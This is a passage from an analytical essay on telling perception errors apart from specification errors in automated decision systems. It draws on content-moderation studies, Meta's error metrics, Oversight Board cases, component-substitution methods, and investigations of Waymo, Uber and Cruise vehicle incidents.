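Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used a small panel to set reference labels for 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. The posts came in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

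They then gave the posts and Bluesky's written policy to vision-language models, which process both text and images. They scored the models by F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60, and Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Every random post that Bluesky's system flagged was unsafe by the panel's labels, but the system flagged only 12% of the unsafe ones. These figures are rough, because the panel judged only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) unsafe.

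Models given only the labels' names and short definitions flagged too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. Some of the models' apparent misreadings were therefore due to missing policy text. Typical past decisions also worked in place of the full policy, with Gemini 3.5 scoring 0.59.

The panel judged 34.6% of the unlabelled lookalike posts unsafe, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as a gap in Bluesky's coverage. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels. No one on the panel was an expert moderator. Bluesky's staff might have read some of those posts and deliberately left them up.

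The clearest sign of borderline cases came from posts on which two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed. Two researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in 40% of cases. Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness and Qwen its exceptions, so both decisions had some basis in the policy.

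The two kappa values are not directly comparable. The first covers a whole collection with many easy posts, including 1,000 from verified organisations that the panel judged entirely safe. The second comes from posts chosen for being contentious and from a question with four possible answers. A panel can therefore agree closely overall and still be an unreliable guide near the boundary of a concept. A safety case that relies on a panel should report its agreement on contested cases separately.

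### Disagreement does not prove ambiguity

Reddit's moderation records show why a developer who wants to count borderline cases separately would be wrong to set aside every case on which people disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, made over five years in 24 Reddit communities. All the communities had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions.

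Many of those disputes began with a bot. One removed a comment by a self-described "europoor" because the word was on a list of racist terms. Another, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". A careful reader would not find either case borderline. The bots made perception errors, which human moderators corrected.

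It is hard to say how common this pattern is. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputed sequences started with a bot and ended with a human, and that in 93% of those a human approval directly followed a bot removal. But they also report that 54% of the actions in disputed cases belonged to cases with no bot at all. The 87% and 54% figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the difference between counting sequences and counting actions.

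Human moderators can also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human actions, the moderator who reversed a decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it. Experienced moderators may be correcting beginners' mistakes, or senior moderators may simply have the final say. About 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, so some reversals may not reflect a judgment about the individual comment.

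In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to work out from the labels alone why raters disagreed. They used 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated by 123 people who were supposed to judge only whether the chatbot's reply was safe. The researchers described each conversation by features such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules that predicted which conversations that person would call unsafe, and compared those rules with the ones fitted to expert labels.

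They first tested the method on labels from a language model that they had told to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and it recovered the difference. With the human raters, it revealed three patterns:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure, because the raters had misunderstood the task.
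- Some thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy did not settle the question, so the researchers class this as policy ambiguity.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers class this as policy ambiguity too.

The fitted rules show what a rater responded to, but not whether the response was a mistake. To decide that, the researchers had to check the instructions, which specified what to rate but not how to treat a change of subject. The paper's main text gives no counts for the three patterns, so it does not show how much disagreement comes from each. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

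Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for a way to predict when people would disagree. They had five copies of a language model judge 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset, each told to emphasise a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Human raters disagreed most on items where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. Their average disagreement on those 127 items was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 where the copies gave different reasons but mostly reached the same decision.

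One such item was a complaint that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. Readers may disagree about it because they value political speech differently or because they cannot tell who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak point out that their method cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out careless labelling. It can only suggest which cases a person should examine more closely.

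### A decision rule for assigning each mismatch

Tai and Li (2026) give a procedure for that closer look in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. They studied two codebooks, which political scientists write to define categories for sorting texts. One sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types, and the other sorts politicians' statements about European summits into four. As with a moderation policy, the reader has to apply written definitions to short texts.

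They had a language model, Llama 3.3, label texts using each codebook, and found the categories where it most often differed from the reference labels. For each pattern of errors, a reviewer then read five of the affected texts, or up to ten if the cause remained unclear, and followed this rule:

| What the reviewer finds | Source of the mismatch | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The written definition clearly supports the reference label | The model | Record it as a model error and leave the codebook alone |
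| The definition clearly supports the model's answer, or similar texts have conflicting reference labels | The reference label | Record a label problem and leave the codebook alone |
| The definition is incomplete, unclear or contradictory, but its authors' concept settles the case | The codebook | Clarify the wording |
| Settling the case would take a new criterion that the concept does not supply | The construct itself | Refer it to experts in the subject |

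Tai and Li rewrote an entry only if most of the reviewed texts showed the same problem with the same clause. In the violence codebook, "assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a clarifying note also applied it to any body found with bullet wounds. The catch-all category "other" had almost no positive definition. After they revised both entries, the model's F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on 1,045 texts not used in the revision. Average F1 across all 12 categories barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, as one would expect from a narrow revision.

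The researchers did not revise the definition of another weak category. In the texts used for diagnosis, the model found only 46% of the reports labelled as government attacks on civilians. But the reference labels were inconsistent, with different labels on nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Rewriting the definition to match those labels would have raised the score but made the codebook worse.

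The last row of the table is the closest to Hart's penumbra. Clarification can make explicit what the authors already meant, but a new criterion changes the concept. Telling the two rows apart takes judgement, and a reviewer who is too confident about the authors' intentions could present a new rule as a clarification. A better score means only that the model now reproduces the reference labels more closely, and as Tai and Li acknowledge, it does not prove that a revision is correct.

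A definition can also be clear to one reader and unclear to another. For the summit codebook, Tai and Li tested a revision based on errors by a second model, Gemma 4. The revision raised Gemma's F1 for the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. They therefore recommend testing each revision on the model that will use it.

### Agreement does not prove correctness

The summit codebook also shows how agreement can be misleading. Tai and Li report that after several rounds of training, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team may have agreed because they had learned conventions that the codebook doesn't contain. If so, a classifier that followed the written definitions perfectly would sometimes be marked wrong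 for disagreeing with the team's labels.

People can also agree because they all made the same mistake. If every rater in the chatbot study had judged the user's words instead of the reply, their agreement would have been just as high.

The absence of a dispute is weak evidence that a moderation decision was right, because sometimes nobody has checked it. Alipour and colleagues asked language models to predict the final decisions in the Reddit logs. Llama 70B scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions but about 0.51 on undisputed cases involving bots, the same as on disputes between humans. Some of those bot decisions may have been wrong but never reviewed by a moderator. Others may have depended on information outside the comment, such as the age of the user's account.

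Agreement on an overall label can also hide errors about particular concepts. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on datasets that merge several kinds of harm into one "unsafe" label. On a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92% of those labelled unsafe. When asked only whether the author had a harmful intention, it identified 25% of the comments labelled as having one. Even so, its accuracy on that question was 92%, because few comments had such an intention. The exact gap is uncertain because the intention labels came from applying fixed thresholds to another model's scores.

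This matters for rules that combine several concepts. A classifier that detects offensive words may score well on the merged label, but it will fail under a rule that allows people to quote offensive words to criticise them.

### Two Oversight Board decisions

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board as an outside body to review its moderation decisions. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts and recommend changes to the rules, which Meta is free to reject. It can therefore identify both perception errors and specification errors, unlike a reviewer who only applies a policy.

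In *Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2021), the Board examined an Instagram post from Brazil that used photographs of breasts to show the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules banned most images of uncovered female nipples but made an exception for breast cancer awareness. An automated system failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image and removed the post. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, and the Board ruled that the removal was wrong. The exception was sound and clearly covered the post, so this was a verdict-changing perception error. The Board recommended better detection of text in images, which is a repair to the classifier.

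*Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a real clip of Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped it so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they had not said. This video met neither condition, so Meta left it up. The Board agreed that Meta had applied the rule correctly but called the rule incoherent, because ordinary editing and fakes of what people did can also mislead viewers. It recommended extending the rule to such videos, and labelling misleading ones instead of removing them if they broke no other rule.

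The Board considered the looping in this video obvious and agreed that the video should stay up. The specification errors would occur in other cases, such as a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software. Reviewing a single post can therefore reveal a fault in a rule even if the rule gives the right verdict on that post.

In an appendix to its report on the Board for the second half of 2025, Meta tracks 43 recommendations about policy and 30 about enforcement. These counts don't show that faulty rules are more common than faulty enforcement, because the Board chooses its cases for their importance and can make several recommendations in one case. In a policy recommendation, the Board may also be asking only for a clearer explanation of an existing rule.

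### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta's main figure for mistaken removals is precision, the share of its removals and other enforcement actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta first released global precision data in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which, as quoted by Social Media Today, gave figures above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram.

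According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is compatible with the previous one, though it sounds far better, because the two have different denominators. Most content is never at risk of removal, so mistakes are a much smaller share of everything people post than of what Meta removes. Since people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, even a rate well below 0.1% can mean many millions of mistakes.

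Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates precision. Reviewers take a sample of the posts it acted on and label each one as violating or not violating "according to our policies". Sometimes two people review a post, and a third settles any disagreement. This process can reveal perception errors, as well as execution errors and malfunctions that led to a wrongful removal, but not specification errors, because the reviewers apply the same policy as the system they are checking. If Meta had no exception for breast cancer awareness, each removal of a post like the Brazilian one would count as correct and raise the measured precision.

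Precision also excludes harmful posts that Meta failed to remove. For those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts, which also depends on reviewers' labels. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how reviewers label the samples. Changing the reference procedure changed the measured prevalence, as one would expect from the first reply to the vagueness objection.

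A change in the rules can also lower the measured prevalence of harmful content. If a new policy no longer counts certain insults as violations, those insults drop out of the measurement while users continue to see them. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, made this criticism after Meta loosened its policies in January 2025 and then reported fewer mistakes with little change in harmful content. Comparing the periods before and after the change fairly would require labelling the same sample of posts under both policies.

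Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that the number of wrongful actions (false positives) rises if Meta takes action on more content, even when precision stays the same. Meta also reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

### What appeals can reveal

Users can appeal most removals, and Meta reports how much content they appeal and how much it later restores. A successful appeal suggests that the first decision misapplied the rule, so a cluster of them can point to a weak classifier. But some reversals involve borderline posts, where two competent reviewers interpreted the rule differently. Restored content also includes more than corrected mistakes. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it includes posts that the company restored because circumstances had changed and posts whose removal it reconsidered without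 an appeal.

Appeals reveal much less about specification errors. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 90 by misapplying a rule and another 60 by correctly applying a bad one. If half of the users in each group appeal and the reviewers apply the rules perfectly, Meta will restore 45 posts from the first group and none from the second. The reversals would suggest an error rate of 4.5%, although 15% of the removals were wrong. The real gap could be larger or smaller, depending on which users appeal.

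Failed appeals may be better evidence about the rules. If many users give the same reason in failed appeals, such as that their post was medical advice, someone with authority over the policy should check whether the policy needs an exception. That person would have to judge the posts by the policy's purpose, which ordinary appeal reviewers do not do.

Meta sometimes makes a "spirit of the policy" allowance for a post that breaks the letter of a rule, if removing the post would defeat the rule's purpose. For example, it left up a call to donate medicines to Sri Lanka during the country's economic crisis, although its rules forbade requests for pharmaceutical drugs. Each allowance marks a specification error that Meta has recognised, so the total number of allowances would give a minimum for the number of such errors. The Oversight Board has asked Meta for that total, broken down by region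 and language. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta was still considering how to share the information.

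## Finding which part caused a failure

Error rates like Meta's summarize many decisions. To explain a single failure, an investigator can correct one component, rerun the system on the same case, and see whether the failure disappears. This method, called component substitution, turns the definitions of the two errors into a procedure, but it works only if the system kept good records.

### Correct one part, then rerun

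Suppose a car has reached a wrong verdict about a school bus. The investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Collect the log, including the concept values that reached the rule, the verdict, the action and the software version.
2. Establish the correct concept values, c(x), and have the named authority settle the intended verdict, H(x), before anyone sees the results of the reruns.
3. Rerun the unchanged rule on the logged values. If the wrong verdict does not come back, the log is missing something or the software behaves randomly, and the later comparisons would be unreliable.
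4. Put in the correct concept values and rerun the same rule.
5. Go back to the logged values, put in a corrected rule and rerun.
6. Make both corrections and rerun. If the verdict is still wrong, the corrected rule has another fault, or the case depends on a concept that the system lacks.

If the logged verdict was right, the failure was an execution error, and the investigator should examine the control software and brakes instead.

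Rerunning the rule on the correct concept values is enough to classify a wrong verdict. If the rerun gives the intended verdict, a perception error changed the verdict and there was no specification error. If the verdict stays the same, there was a specification error, and any perception error didn't affect the verdict. If the rerun gives a different wrong verdict, both errors occurred.

The remaining reruns show which repairs would work. In the earlier example of a school bus flashing yellow lights, the rule wrongly requires a stop and the classifier misses them.

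| Concept value | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logged (lights off) | Original (stop for yellow) | Proceed |
| Corrected (yellow) | Original (stop for yellow) | Stop |
| Logged (lights off) | Corrected (slow for yellow) | Proceed |
| Corrected (yellow) | Corrected (slow for yellow) | Slow down, as intended |

Neither repair is enough by itself. The investigator can also correct the concepts one at a time to find out which misreading changed the verdict.

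Rerunning a rule takes only a calculation, but a whole drive needs a simulator because other road users would have reacted to the car's changed behaviour. The longer the simulation, the more its result depends on assumptions about those reactions.

### A test on image captions

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) is an early full demonstration of the method. Other researchers had already replaced parts of vision systems with people to find the weakest part. Nushi and colleagues wanted to predict how much the whole system would gain from improving each part.

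Their system captioned photographs using three trained parts in sequence. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the picture. A language model then composed the 500 most likely captions from those words, without access to the picture. Finally, a reranker compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 images, and a majority of raters found the caption satisfactory for 57.8% of them. Workers then corrected the output of one part at a time. They added or removed words in the detector's list, deleted captions that were badly written or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the later parts again and had workers rate the new captions.

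| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The reranker comes last in the chain, so a person who picks the best of ten captions also makes up for some mistakes by the earlier parts. The 27% gain therefore does not mean that the reranker caused the most failures. Picking a caption also could not fix every failure, because for 19.2% of the images most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

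Some repairs made the output worse. When workers corrected only the detector's words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. One picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer as well. After workers corrected the list, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original caption.

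Other failures remained after every repair. For example, the system could not caption a picture of a guitar properly because "guitar" was not in its vocabulary. A driving rule has the same problem if it depends on a concept the car has no classifier for.

The experiment shows how to carry out component substitution, but not how to separate perception errors from specification errors. Caption quality varies by degree, and the captioning system had no written rule to compare with an intended verdict. The method also requires parts that exchange information people can read and correct. For the captioning system, the full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850.

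### Why blame depends on the order of repairs

It can be hard to divide the blame between a classifier and a rule when both are wrong. In the case of the bus flashing yellow, the verdict becomes right only when the investigator has corrected both, so whichever she corrects second seems to have caused the whole failure.

One solution is to average each part's credit over every possible order. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Here, the classifier and the rule each get half the blame. The shares always add up to the total improvement.

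But the same shares can also arise when either repair is enough by itself. For example, the classifier may report a loading bus's signals as "unknown" when the rule's instruction for that value is "proceed". Whichever repair comes first gets all the credit, so the average is again half each. The averages therefore don't show whether the developer has to make both repairs, as in the yellow-light case, or can choose the easier one, as she can here.

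Averages can also be misleading across many cases. The invented highway route, where some errors cancelled out, gives these figures per 1,000 encounters:

| Order of repairs | Wrong verdicts | Credit to classifier | Credit to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, then rule | 50 → 70 → 0 | −20 | 70 |
| Rule, then classifier | 50 → 20 → 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | | 0 | 50 |

Once the rule is correct, the classifier causes all 20 remaining wrong verdicts, even though repairing it seems to have no benefit on average. In each of the 20, the car passes a loading school bus.

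The shares of blame also depend on how the investigator divides up the system. If a failure disappears only after she repairs both the classifier and the rule, each gets half. If she counts the camera software and the tracking software as separate parts, and the failure disappears only after she repairs both of them and the rule, each of the three gets a third. Perception's share rises from a half to two thirds because she counted it as two parts instead of one.

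Responsibility depends on facts that the calculation leaves out. The team that wrote the rule may have known for a year that the classifier often missed yellow lights, or the classifier team may have promised that it didn't. A court or regulator would want to know who could have foreseen the failure and who could have easily prevented it. An investigator should therefore report the result of every rerun, not just the average.

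Averaging over all orders takes a lot of testing for systems with many parts, because it requires a result for every combination of repairs, or 8 results for three parts and 1,024 for ten. The results for the captioning system cover five of its eight combinations. Repairing the parts one at a time gained a total of 27.5 percentage points, but repairing all three together gained 29.1, which suggests that some captions needed more than one repair.

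### Statistical fault attribution

Component substitution requires correct values for every case, and people usually have to supply them. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose a way to compare the parts of a system over many runs without those values.

Testers alter each test image, for example by adding artificial fog, and run the system on both versions. For each part, they specify a relation that should hold between its two outputs, called a metamorphic relation. In fog, an object detector may miss some objects, but it should not report new ones, relabel those it still detects or move their bounding boxes much. The software also records which parts ran and what each one received and produced.

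A run counts as a failure if any part breaks its relation. Each part's score is roughly the share of failed runs in which it broke its relation. Its share of the blame is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Suppose that in 100 failed runs, the detector breaks its relation in 80 and a sign classifier does so in 40, with some overlap. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets two thirds of the blame.

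Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a vision system for inspecting railways, in which a detector passes certain objects, such as speed signs, to specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest blame score under all ten kinds of image corruption they list. In fog it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The scores are meant to be shares of blame, but they add up to 1.05 for changes in brightness and only 0.25 for one kind of noise, so they are more useful as a rough ranking.

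In a simpler check on three image classifiers, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It identified a custom-built network as the weakest, although another, VGG16, was slightly less accurate (79.84% against 80.00%).

SETA can look for weak parts while the whole system is running, without requiring people to label every intermediate output. But it tests whether outputs are stable, not whether they are correct. A classifier that mistakes every school bus for a delivery truck, in both fog and sunshine, does not violate any relation. A bad rule that gives the same wrong verdict in both runs doesn't either, so SETA cannot detect most specification errors.

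Chowdhury and D'Souza also acknowledge that the dependencies observed in their records may not be the true causal ones. If fog makes the detector draw a box in the wrong place, the sign classifier receives a badly cropped image and may misread the sign. The classifier's score then rises, even though the classifier might have read a well-cropped image correctly. An investigator could check this by component substitution, giving the classifier the box from the clear image. SETA is therefore best used to decide which parts to test by substitution.

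### A Waymo car and a wrong "No"

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has published a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was a clear day. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

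The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

The correct answer was "Yes". The formulas apply whether a concept value comes from a classifier or a person. This was a verdict-changing perception error if the car acted on the "No" and would have kept waiting after a "Yes". The sequence of events supports the first condition. The second is plausible, since Texas law requires the car to wait, but the NTSB's account includes no rerun with the answer changed.

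The account is also unclear about what the car's own classifier reported and what the assistant could see. The car may have recognised the bus and asked only for confirmation, or it may have stopped because its classification was uncertain. The question combined two concepts, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would at least have shown which concept the assistant misread.

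Even if the wrong answer was decisive, the best repair might be to change the rule. For instance, Waymo could forbid the car to pass based on one person's answer while its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm. This would have helped only if the sensors had detected the arm, which is also unclear from the account.

The NTSB reported that a person gave a wrong answer, but described the probable cause as still under investigation. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two days after the preliminary account, presents that answer as the cause of the failure because it was the last wrong value before it.

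### The recall and the incidents after it

The December 2025 recall concerned a different cause of the same outcome. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In its recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo explained that a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations.

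Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The features for avoiding priority vehicles were older and had not caused this problem before. Waymo fixed this by changing the priorities so that keeping clear of other vehicles no longer outweighed waiting for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.

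This makes the failure hard to classify. If the cars were not in anyone's way, it was a perception error, because the new prediction method gave a wrong concept value and a correct one would have kept the cars waiting. If they were in the way, it was a specification error, because the rule had the wrong priorities. The recall report does not distinguish between these cases. Changing the priorities should fix the problem in either case, so the repair is not evidence of which error occurred.

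Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025. The same release included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so comparing incidents before and after it would not isolate the effect of the new priorities.

Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Claims Journal describes an earlier incident in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

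In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem and what had caused the later incidents. It found that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential in its filing. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

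A majority of incidents coming after the repair does not show that the repair failed. If there were 12 incidents in the eight weeks before it and 18 in the 30 weeks after it, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.6. These figures are invented, and a proper comparison would also need the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. The later incidents may also have had other causes, as the one on 12 January seems to have. Waymo had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns, according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, so it was at least studying how well its cars recognised the signals.

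NHTSA had already asked for much of the evidence that component substitution requires. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how often its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and under what criteria a car or remote assistant may decide to pass one. For each incident, it asks for video and the car's planned path, plus perception and planning data where the video alone does not explain the car's decision. With those records and the right software version, Waymo's engineers could change one value at a time and rerun the decision.

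The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He asked whether the behaviour was new or had always been there. Waymo's recall report dates one cause to the August release, but that does not explain the incidents after the repair.

Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other problems, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One is that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This failure looks similar from the outside whether the cars misread the signals or read them correctly but gave them too low a priority.

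### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that she was crossing outside a crosswalk and that a human operator was in the driver's seat.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to a summary of the NTSB's findings by Smart Cities Dive. But the software kept changing its label for her and did not settle on "pedestrian". It also did not predict that she would cross, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the software restarted its tracking each time the label changed, so it lost the record of her earlier movement and did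 not recognise that she was heading into the car's path.

If an investigator gave the software the label "pedestrian" from the beginning, it would keep a continuous track of the pedestrian, but it might still predict that she would not cross. If the investigator instead corrected the assumption about crosswalks and left the changing labels alone, the software would still lose track of her movement. The record supports the conclusion that both weaknesses contributed, but it does not establish whether repairing only one would have been enough.

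By the formulas, both weaknesses led to a perception error, because the software gave the wrong value for whether she was moving into the car's path. That is true even though a person designed the assumption about crosswalks. Under ISO 21448, the assumption would be an insufficiency of specification.

The car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it had the important concept right, but Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. At 40 mph, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Immediate hard braking might therefore have removed most of the car's speed before it reached her, although any delay in the brakes would have reduced the benefit.

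Whether the gradual slowdown was a specification error depends on what the system was supposed to do in an emergency. Uber relied on the operator to take over, but Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The software could also have been a cause, since a crash can have several necessary causes. If H(x) is what the car should do given an inattentive operator, the car should have braked hard.

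Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is evidence that better software could have prevented the crash. But Uber had made extensive changes by then, so the result does not show which of them was needed. To find out, its engineers would have had to add the changes to the old software separately and in combination.

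### Cruise's pedestrian crash in 2023

The robotaxi in the earlier example from Koopman and Widen, which hit a pedestrian and then dragged her, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause.

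Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before another vehicle threw her into its path, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The car hit her at 18.6 mph. It then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. Smart Cities Dive reports that the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

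The car also failed to recognise that she was underneath it. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view, according to Carrier Management (2024). But her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, Electrek (2024) reports.

There is good evidence in the record that the car would probably have stayed where it was if it had classified the impact as frontal, since Exponent attributed the pull-over to the wrong classification. The pull-over therefore resulted from a verdict-changing perception error. Correctly reporting a person under the car would presumably have prevented the pull-over too, although that depends on how the planning software would have used the information.

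At Cruise, either better perception or the more cautious rule discussed earlier would probably have prevented the dragging. The rule could have worked even though the car misidentified the type of collision, because the car had detected an impact. In Uber's crash, the developers may have needed to fix both the labels and the assumption about crosswalks.

The investigation also provides a standard for H(x). Its report, as quoted by IoT World Today, concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact "of some sort" and would not have driven on without investigating. By that standard, pulling over immediately would often be wrong after a real side impact too, for example if the car had knocked over a cyclist. The rule may therefore have contained a specification error that did not cause this failure and that a better collision classifier would not have revealed.

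The role of the people supervising the car is less certain. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's remote assistance team was in contact with the vehicle that evening, but that the investigation could not establish exactly what its members saw. So nobody can tell whether clearer information would have let them intervene or whether the car moved too soon.

The evidence also comes from investigators Cruise hired. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. This is mainly a reason for caution about the legal findings. The technical findings are harder to check because the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024). Outside engineers can follow its main conclusions, but they would need the car's logs and software to repeat the substitutions.

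## Concepts that cannot be read off the scene: military targeting

Good video usually shows whether a school bus had its lamps on, but the laws of war depend on facts that video often cannot establish, such as how an enemy uses a building or whether a man in the street belongs to an armed group. Buildings that look identical can differ in legal status, and a building's status can change overnight. Investigators of a wrongful strike therefore have to find out where the attacker's belief about the target came from, as well as what the sensors recorded.

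### The rule of distinction

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a strike on an Iranian school, describes the treaty's definition of a military objective as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

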